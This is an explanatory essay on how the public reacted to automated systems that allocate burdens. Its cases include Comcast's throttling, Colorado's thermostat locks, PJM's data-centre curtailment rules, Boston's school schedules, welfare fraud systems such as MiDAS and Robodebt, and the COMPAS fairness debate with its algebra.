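Customers noticed that their uploads kept failing, and technology websites began reporting their complaints in August 2007. A Comcast spokesman replied that "we don't throttle any traffic". The Associated Press then ran its own tests around the country and reported in October that the company was interfering with uploads. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) of the FCC, the federal communications regulator, records how Comcast's account then changed. The company first said that it acted only during heavy congestion. But Robert Topolski, a customer, had found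 that about 40 per cent of his BitTorrent uploads were reset at whatever hour he tested. Comcast eventually admitted that its system acted regardless of congestion.

Free Press, a campaign group, filed a complaint with the FCC in November 2007, and more than 20,000 people wrote in to support action. They wanted the regulator to stop Comcast's interference and also objected to its deception. In *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*, the FCC's chairman compared Comcast to a post office that opens a letter, decides not to deliver it and returns it marked "address unknown".

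The FCC voted three to two against Comcast in August 2008. It assumed for the sake of argument that easing congestion was an important goal, but found that interrupting BitTorrent connections was a poor way to achieve it. A customer who used BitTorrent lightly could lose a connection, while someone who uploaded huge files by another method at the busiest hour was unaffected. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, told the FCC that it would be ridiculous to blame a traffic jam around Washington on the blue cars, even if removing them would end it.

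Comcast could also gain commercially from making BitTorrent unreliable, whether or not that was its motive, because people could use BitTorrent to watch video that competed with Comcast's own video-on-demand service. By contrast, a website's owner gains nothing by sending a request to an overloaded server.

The FCC did not object to managing congestion itself. It suggested charging the heaviest users more or slowing them down, whatever software they used. It ordered Comcast to disclose its practices within 30 days and end them by the end of the year. Comcast pointed out that there was no fine and that it had set itself the same deadline four months earlier. According to an analyst's letter to the FCC, the replacement system would try to share capacity fairly among users instead of among types of traffic. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2010 because the FCC lacked the legal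 authority to make it, as the Benton Institute's *Comcast Throttles Peer-to-Peer Traffic* recounts. By then Comcast had already changed its method, so the complainants had got most of what they wanted.

### Colorado's locked thermostats

Comcast's customers had never agreed to the interference. Many Colorado households were angry when their electricity company adjusted their air conditioning, even though they had given it permission.

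On a hot day, air conditioners can push demand for electricity close to the limit of what power stations can supply. Supply and demand have to balance at every moment, so a company that cannot raise supply has to lower demand. Xcel Energy, which has about 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, gave those who joined its AC Rewards programme a $100 credit and $25 a year. In return, it could remotely raise the temperature setting on their smart thermostats. Customers could normally lower it again, but not during an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022).

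Xcel declared an energy emergency in Colorado on 30 August 2022, when temperatures reached about 90°F (32°C) and, as KNSI (2022) reported, a power plant had gone offline. It locked the thermostats of some 22,000 customers, fewer than 2 per cent of its customers in the state, for hours. The lockout made them uncomfortable but helped protect the supply for everyone else.

The people affected found out when they tried to cool their homes. One customer told a local television station that he had always been able to override such messages, but this time his thermostat stayed locked at 78 or 79°F. Others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Dozens complained on social media that they wanted control of their own thermostats. The company answered that customers had chosen to join, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

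Xcel's answer is partly convincing. The customers had taken the money, and the programme would be of little use in an emergency if everyone could leave when they were needed. But Boston 25 News reported that Xcel had not used the lock in the six years since the programme began. Customers had learned from experience that they could refuse, and they discovered the exception on a day when refusing mattered most to them. Their consent, given years earlier for a small payment, made the decision easier to defend but did not make them accept it.

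Xcel also could not spread the burden as a load balancer does by sending web requests to other servers, because an air conditioner in one house cannot cool another. A day of heat may be much harder on an elderly or sick person than on a neighbour who is out at work.

The lock ended within hours, and the anger it caused appears to have led to no ruling against the company. During another hot spell in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. and to put off using large appliances. That request was voluntary, but it does not show that the company had given up emergency locks.

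### Data centres and the order of power cuts

Xcel enrolled volunteers whose electricity demand it could reduce. There is now a larger dispute in the United States over who should lose power first when there are not enough volunteers or power stations.

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States and parts of the Midwest. It expects peak demand to rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, roughly 30 of them from data centres, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Its auction to secure supply for 2028–29 fell about 6.8 gigawatts short. In January 2026 its board told staff to let large new users connect on the condition that the grid could cut their supply in a shortage. PJM's *Board Directed 'Connect and Manage' Problem / Opportunity Statement* (2026) describes the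 purpose as protecting residential customers from outages.

PJM submitted a detailed plan in August to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. Under the plan, PJM could call for cuts in supply to new sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts before turning to existing customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. A data centre could avoid this obligation by paying for enough new generating capacity to cover its own demand. PJM proposed to compensate companies for the reductions.

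PJM would divide the total reduction among local areas in proportion to each area's new large demand without matching generation. If it needed to cut 1,000 megawatts, and one area had 3,000 megawatts of such demand while the other had 1,000, they would have to cut 750 and 250 megawatts respectively. States and local electricity distributors would then choose which customers had to use less, as Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains. PJM could not choose them itself because it had no authority over individual retail customers' electricity use.

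FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, saying that the rules for cutting supply intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the matter largely to the states. Within days, a federal emergency order authorised a power distributor to move large customers onto backup power if necessary (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). In November, PJM and other grid operators submitted new proposals for connecting large users. PJM proposed to study requests from large users and power stations together in a single one-year review, while other proposals dealt with flexible demand and with customers who bring their own supply (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

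PJM's rule drew objections before anyone had lost power under it. A company planning a data centre can read a draft rule, work out how it would be treated in a shortage and pay lawyers to oppose it. Most of Xcel's customers learned what the emergency exception meant only when their thermostats stopped responding. The argument over PJM's plan is also mainly about a written order of priority for who keeps power. People in PJM's control room would decide when to apply it, and better software would not settle whether a new data centre should lose power before an older factory.

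PJM's rejected plan, like Comcast's method, singled out a class of user. PJM had a stronger case for doing so, because data centres account for most of the growth in demand, whereas Comcast interfered with BitTorrent even when its network was not congested. But users who are singled out for a good reason may still object, particularly when they can afford to.

### Boston's bus routes and school bells

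Boston is a closer comparison because its school district used the same team's work for two related decisions in the same year, and the public reacted to them very differently.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a Boston Public Schools competition to design better bus routes. Its software assigned pupils to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. The president of the bus drivers' union predicted weeks of late arrivals, like those that had followed an earlier attempt to redraw routes by computer. There were problems on the first day of term in September 2017, but the superintendent, Tommy Chang, said early figures suggested that buses might have been more punctual than the year before, according to WBUR's *On Day 1, Boston School Buses Falter* (2017). *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports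 that the district cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent and used the software again the following year.

The district also asked the team to help reset school start times. Officials wanted teenagers to start later, because research linked more sleep to better test scores. Bus costs made this difficult. Suppose a district has 90 bus runs each morning, each an hour long. If every school opens at 8:30, it needs 90 buses. If a third of the runs serve schools that open at 7:30, a third at 8:30 and a third at 9:30, it needs only 30, because each bus can make three runs. Spreading out the start times is a form of load balancing, but some children have to start early. Boston gave many of the early times to elementary schools.

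The district had consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, partly at 17 community meetings. The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the new policy unanimously, and on 7 December 2017 families received a list of the new times. The changes affected 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools. The Henderson School's start time moved from 8:30 to 7:15, as WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported, and some other schools would have opened two hours earlier. A city councillor's office listed each school's change in a spreadsheet, so parents could compare their own school's loss with everyone else's.

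Parents could easily identify the harm and the people responsible. Younger children would also finish earlier, and GBH (2017) reported parents' complaint that this would shift the cost of after-school care to families. The district hoped to spend any savings on classrooms, but a parent who had to pay for two more hours of care each afternoon would lose money immediately. Metro reported that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. Hundreds of parents packed a School Committee meeting to demand that it reconsider. One told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to a press report reproduced by QUEST, a parents' group.

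On 22 December, fifteen days after families saw the list, Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter that WHDH published, he maintained that the schedule would have helped pupils of all ages academically but acknowledged that it had disrupted family life more than the district intended.

The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) blames the consultation. Families could agree that teenagers needed more sleep without realising what this would mean for a six-year-old, and the district had not shown them specific schedules or let them try out the model. Earlier disclosure would probably have helped, but it might also have started the same dispute sooner, since *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the district's survey had found parents with opposing preferences within every school.

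Dislike of software and distrust of the district do not easily explain the difference in reception, because both were present when the bus routes changed. However, the new school hours could burden families more, by forcing a parent to change jobs or pay for care, while a new route might move a child's stop or change the time of the ride. Parents also received the new hours in a single list and could compare each one with the old time, but nobody published a similar list of who would have a longer walk to the bus.

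The routing software remained in use after the dispute. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reported that by 2019 the software was set to expand to more schools.

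## Fraud detection in card payments and in welfare

Fraud detection has caused far more dispute in welfare than in card payments. Cardholders have payments wrongly blocked every day but rarely protest. Welfare agencies that wrongly accused people of fraud have faced class actions and a royal commission, and in the Netherlands the government resigned.

### Scores and thresholds

A typical fraud model learns from past cases that someone has sorted into honest and fraudulent. The software identifies which features were more common among the frauds, such as an unusual delivery address or several purchases within minutes, and combines them into a score for each new case. The operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts.

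The method goes back at least to around 2003, when American Banker described Falcon, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) that many large card issuers used. Falcon built profiles of cardholders' behaviour from billions of transactions and scored each new transaction from 0 to 1,000. The issuer usually chose the cut-off. A rival product used a 100-point scale, on which a shop might accept any order that scored up to 40, ask staff to check those between 40 and 60, and refuse the rest.

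### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent payments and only 0.2 per cent of the 999,000 honest ones. That produces 800 true alarms and 1,998 false positives, so 71 per cent of the 2,798 alarms are false.

The share of alarms that are correct is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 0.1% of cases are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.2% of honest cases, about 29% of the cases it flags are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, even a low rate of wrongly flagged honest cases can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

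The ratios in American Banker were worse than this. In an example from Falcon's maker, only one of the 16 orders a shop received with a score of 800 looked fraudulent. At a score of 600, one in 40 did.

The same model would do far better in a welfare system where 2 per cent of claims were fraudulent. Out of 1,000,000 claims, it would raise 16,000 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so only 11 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. If people objected mainly to false alarms, card screening should be more controversial than welfare screening. But welfare agencies have a harder task than this example suggests. A bank can ask a cardholder whether a payment was genuine and usually get a reliable answer at once, whereas a welfare agency has to work out whether a claimant was overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant meant to deceive.

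### What a wrong alarm costs

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fraud through. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the bank's model catches 60 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of honest payments. It now raises 600 true alarms and about 500 false ones, and misses 400 frauds instead of 200.

The better threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a false alarm costs it $5, the lower threshold costs about $50,000 and the higher one about $82,500, so the bank should accept the extra false alarms. But if each false alarm cost $1,000, as it easily could when it stopped someone's rent money, the lower threshold would cost about $2.04 million and the higher one about $580,000.

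A welfare agency would reach the second result only if it counted what claimants lose, and most of those losses fall outside its budget. A bank or shop bears more of the cost of its mistakes, because when it refuses an honest customer it loses the sale and perhaps the customer. It may still accept many such mistakes. For example, a shop that earns $10 on a $1,000 item but loses $1,000 if the buyer is a fraudster can refuse almost 100 honest orders to stop one fraud and still come out ahead.

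### A blocked card payment

When a card fails at a supermarket till, the bank usually messages the customer within seconds to ask whether the payment was genuine. The customer replies yes and tries again, and the payment goes through. Twenty years ago, the bank would immediately phone or e-mail instead. In both cases, the bank accepts the customer's word and no dispute follows.

At the error rate in the first example, a customer who makes 500 payments a year would be wrongly blocked about once a year. Many people see the block as evidence that the bank is protecting their money, so a false alarm may even increase their trust.

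Some mistakes take longer to fix. A traveller whose phone does not work abroad may be unable to answer the message. An online shop may cancel an order without giving a reason, and the buyer will probably go elsewhere. American Banker cited estimates that online merchants rejected about 6 per cent of purchase requests and that a third of the rejections were mistakes. The legitimate orders they refused came to about 2 per cent of sales, while fraud cost them about 1 per cent of revenue. Many of the buyers they refused probably never learned that a fraud score was the reason. Card companies publish little about who gets wrongly refused, so some groups of customers could be wrongly refused much more often than others without knowing it.

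### Who pays when the bank misses a fraud

The law also gives cardholders little reason to argue about fraud the software misses. In the United States, a credit card holder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, and the card networks usually waive even that. In court, the issuer has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Debit cards have weaker protection: a customer can lose up to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days of noticing, up to $500 if they report it later, and more if they ignore a bank statement for over 60 days.

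European Union rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorised payments on a lost or stolen card to €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It also bears the burden of proof, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough.

These rules make banks and merchants pay for most card fraud, which gives them a reason to build good models and to block a lot of payments. Customers get protection from fraud in exchange for occasional delays, and the rules provide no compensation to anyone when a payment is wrongly blocked.

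Disputes are more common where customers bear the loss. American banks often refuse to refund customers who were tricked into sending money through the payment app Zelle, because the customers authorised the transfers. In December 2024 the federal consumer regulator sued Zelle's operator and three large banks, alleging that customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years. The regulator dropped the case three months later, but New York's attorney general sued the operator in August 2025.

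### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules instead of a model trained on past cases. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and explains how it worked.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' wage reports and sent a questionnaire to any claimant whose records did not match. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they received paper letters. If no answer came, the rules treated the claimant as having committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which fraud requires.

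Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued demands for repayment, penalties and interest. If claimants did not pay, it arranged to seize their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had left her job voluntarily, which could make her ineligible, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS put a questionnaire in her online account and e-mailed her to check it. She did not respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her $7,095 for benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. Cahoo said she did not know about the finding until she was preparing for bankruptcy, but she admitted deleting e-mails from the agency, and the court noted that her testimony suggested some earlier knowledge. The agency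 did not reconsider her case until about February 2017.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations. It had also suggested warning claimants that the questionnaire concerned fraud and that they had to answer it. The agency's new form left out both warnings. Staff handled some cases, but they used the same rules as the software.

Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the claimants, reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent many notices to old addresses and treated a finding as final if the claimant missed the deadline. Kohl also found that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

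The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The system's error rate is often given as 93 per cent, a figure from an early review in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part.

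In total, the agency reversed about 70 per cent of the findings, almost the same as the 71 per cent of alarms that were false in the card example. An error rate that a bank might tolerate was disastrous in Michigan because each alarm led to a formal finding of fraud and a large debt.

The agency reported that in most reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so only the fraud accusation and the penalty were wrong. In other cases, the agency had wrongly spread a worker's pay for a three-month period evenly over the weeks, which made some people appear to have been working while they claimed benefits. This accounted for 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals in one batch of staff-assisted cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

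Claimants sued in 2015, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement seven years later. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, and about 3,000 people shared $20 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who had lost homes and cars and were still failing credit checks. The officials who had supervised the system avoided personal liability when a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to the summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

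### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made the same mistake with wage data on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt took people's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over the year. It compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported to the welfare agency, and treated any gap as a possible overpayment.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as if they were overpaid $450 each fortnight, or $5,850 in total, even though they reported all their income correctly and owe nothing.

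An expert commissioned by the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the calculation assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is a bad assumption for people who don't work regular full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file and could ask employers for records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves or face a debt, possibly with an automatic 10 per cent penalty, according to a passage of the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. This could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress. The agency was supposed to exempt certain vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed, as Community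 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and collected about A$751 million of it. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. The government kept using income averaging even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful.

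The inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in 2023, criticised the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal for failing to hinder the scheme, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). So Australians could complain to several bodies, but a successful complaint might cancel one person's debt and leave the calculation in use for everyone else.

A class action forced a settlement of about A$112 million, which a court approved in 2021. In June 2026 the court replaced it with a larger settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reported. Fixed rules made such a case easier to bring because the same unlawful calculation had affected hundreds of thousands of people, who could then sue together. Cardholders whose payments a model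 blocks may have little in common, which would make a joint case harder.

### Childcare benefits and SyRI in the Netherlands

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The authority read the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare bill might have to return a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019.

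From 2013, the authority also used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to give applications a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why a score was high.

The model caused only part of the scandal. In an early case, investigators acting on their own suspicions stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman criticised this as disproportionate in 2017. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the authority for its files. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month, having promised each victim at least €30,000.

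SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system for finding possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. A 2014 law allowed it to combine 17 categories of government data about people, including their work, housing, debts and benefits. The system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for the less probable ones. If the total passed a cut-off, an analyst checked the case and could issue a risk report, which officials could keep for two years. The person concerned usually did not know about the report.

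Civil rights groups and two writers sued the state, and a trade union joined them. Because they were challenging the law itself, they did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused any of them. The state called SyRI a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and refused to reveal the indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid them.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify a tool like SyRI. But the judges could not tell whether the state's description of the system was correct. They found the law insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and ruled that it violated the right to private life. They also noted that officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which risked unintentionally linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background.

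Banks keep their card fraud models secret for the same reason. But a cardholder can show that a payment was legitimate without understanding the model, while a welfare claimant may be unable to answer a suspicion of fraud without knowing what caused it.

| System | How it selected or judged people | Type of method |
|---|---|---|
| Card screening | Score based on past payments, with a threshold | Statistical model, often combined with fixed rules |
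| MiDAS | Mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires | Fixed rules |
| Robodebt | Annual income spread evenly over fortnights | Fixed rules |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk scores and investigators' own suspicions | Statistical model and human judgement |
| SyRI | Points for risk indicators, with a threshold | Secret, but a simple decision tree according to the state |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

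Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its statistical model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and picked out those that staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and trained it on past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of applicants, excluding nationality and gender. The city also consulted outside experts and tested for bias. The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Excluding nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can be related to it. The developers then reduced the difference by giving some past cases more weight in training.

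In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

The city had to choose which group differences to correct, and definitions of fairness can conflict. But a council representing benefit recipients had raised a more basic objection. It did not want the city to treat people who asked for help as potential cheats, and removing bias from the scores would not have resolved that. The city's safeguards did at least let officials find the problems during a trial rather than after years of false accusations.

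### Closed bank accounts

Financial screening has sometimes become a political issue. Banks also use software to look for money laundering. It flags unusual patterns, such as repeated cash deposits, and staff decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. American institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. A bank worried about a customer may close the account, and the law forbids it to reveal that it has filed a report.

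These customers are more like welfare claimants than like people with a blocked card. They may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, they often get no explanation, and they cannot fix the problem by text message. For years, Muslim charities and small businesses complained about account closures but attracted little attention.

In Britain that changed in 2023, when the private bank Coutts decided to close the account of Nigel Farage, a well-known politician. Farage used a legal request to obtain the bank's file on him, then published it. The file showed that staff had discussed his political views and the risk to the bank's reputation, along with commercial reasons. A committee had made the decision, and no fraud score was at issue. The chief executive of NatWest, which owns Coutts, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist. An initial review by the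 financial regulator found no case in which political views were the main reason for a closure, but it relied on data from the banks and did not settle the matter.

In the United States, conservatives, gun businesses and cryptocurrency companies accused banks of closing accounts for political reasons. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directing regulators to stop criticising banks for "reputation risk" and to look for banks that had turned away customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

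The order deals with banks' motives, so it does little for a customer whose honest deposits look like money laundering. Britain's response has a similar gap. Since April 2026, banks there have had to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account opened under a new contract, with exceptions for suspected financial crime.

### Recent rulings, and Britain's new test

The judges in the SyRI case did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under European data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled on a similar question, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. In February 2025, it added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how their data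 led to the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

If courts apply the same reasoning to fraud scores, agencies will find it harder to defend a secret model by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. But these rulings do not ban automated fraud checks, because national laws can permit them if the laws include suitable safeguards. The rulings also do not bind British courts.

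Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that chooses which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers have warned some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The reviews look for any incorrect payment. A claimant may be receiving too much or too little, with or without fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

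That distinction matters for what the government says about its use of AI. In October, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of them had proved correct, and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures. That answer can be true even if a model selects claims for a general review and some of those reviews later lead to fraud investigations.

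The department has had trouble with bias before. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the department's internal assessment of an earlier model, used to detect fraud in requests for advance payments, had found differences in results by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

A review can also be a burden regardless of how the department selects the claim. Claimants may have to send bank statements and other evidence, and their payments can stop if they do not respond. In December a disabled woman said that repeated reviews had "destroyed" her life and that the department had known about her history of suicidal thoughts, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026).

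## Risk scores in courts, hiring and lending

A welfare fraud score concerns something that has already happened, so a claimant with the right payslips may be able to prove it wrong. Courts, employers and lenders use scores to predict what people will do next. A defendant cannot disprove a forecast, and if a judge keeps the defendant in jail because of it, nobody will find out whether it was right. In the United States, court scores have drawn far more public criticism than credit scores, although credit scores affect many more people.

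### What COMPAS takes in and what a judge sees

The best-known court score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from a company formerly called Northpointe. It predicts recidivism (committing another crime), which is usually measured by whether the person is arrested again.

Staff take the information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, counted 137 questions. They cover topics such as past arrests, whether a parent went to prison and how many friends use illegal drugs, but none are about race. According to Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items identify needs, such as drug treatment, and are not used in the risk score. The company treats the formula as a trade secret.

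The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the COMPAS report that a judge receives. A bar chart shows the person's risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A separate section lists the person's needs. COMPAS labels scores up to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium, and 8 to 10 as high.

A score of 8 ranks the defendant against other people and does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. People with the same label can have quite different risks. In Broward County, Florida, 61 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women.

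### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and published its findings in May 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters matched pretrial scores to court records by name and date of birth, then checked who had been booked into jail for a new offence within two years. They ignored traffic tickets and missed court dates, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

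The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

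The third row of the table caused the outcry. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a COMPAS score that predicted they would. The opposite error was more common with white defendants, and almost half of those who did reoffend had low scores.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, saying that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending and that the score was equally accurate for both. The table's last row supports this. Black and white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended at similar rates, so a judge could read such a score in much the same way for either group.

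COMPAS was not especially accurate for anyone. Given a random pair of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* in 2018 that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica had wrongly included some reoffenders whom it had not followed for a full two years. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from about 36 per cent to 45 per cent. It hardly changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

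ProPublica also made a less well-supported claim, that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of the secret formula from public data and reached conclusions that conflict with some of ProPublica's. The score seems to fall with age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's adjustment allowed for, so some of the apparent effect of race may be an effect of age.

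### Why both could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and a short piece of algebra shows that a score will rarely do well on both measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set it out using four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
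- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

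FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50 per cent, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of flags are correct, it must flag 500 people altogether, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40 per cent of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

In the second group the base rate is 30 per cent. The score flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 reoffenders. The other 120 are wrongly flagged, and they make up about 17 per cent of the 700 people who do not reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

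The false positive rate in the first group could fall to 17 per cent without changing the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, but the score would then miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

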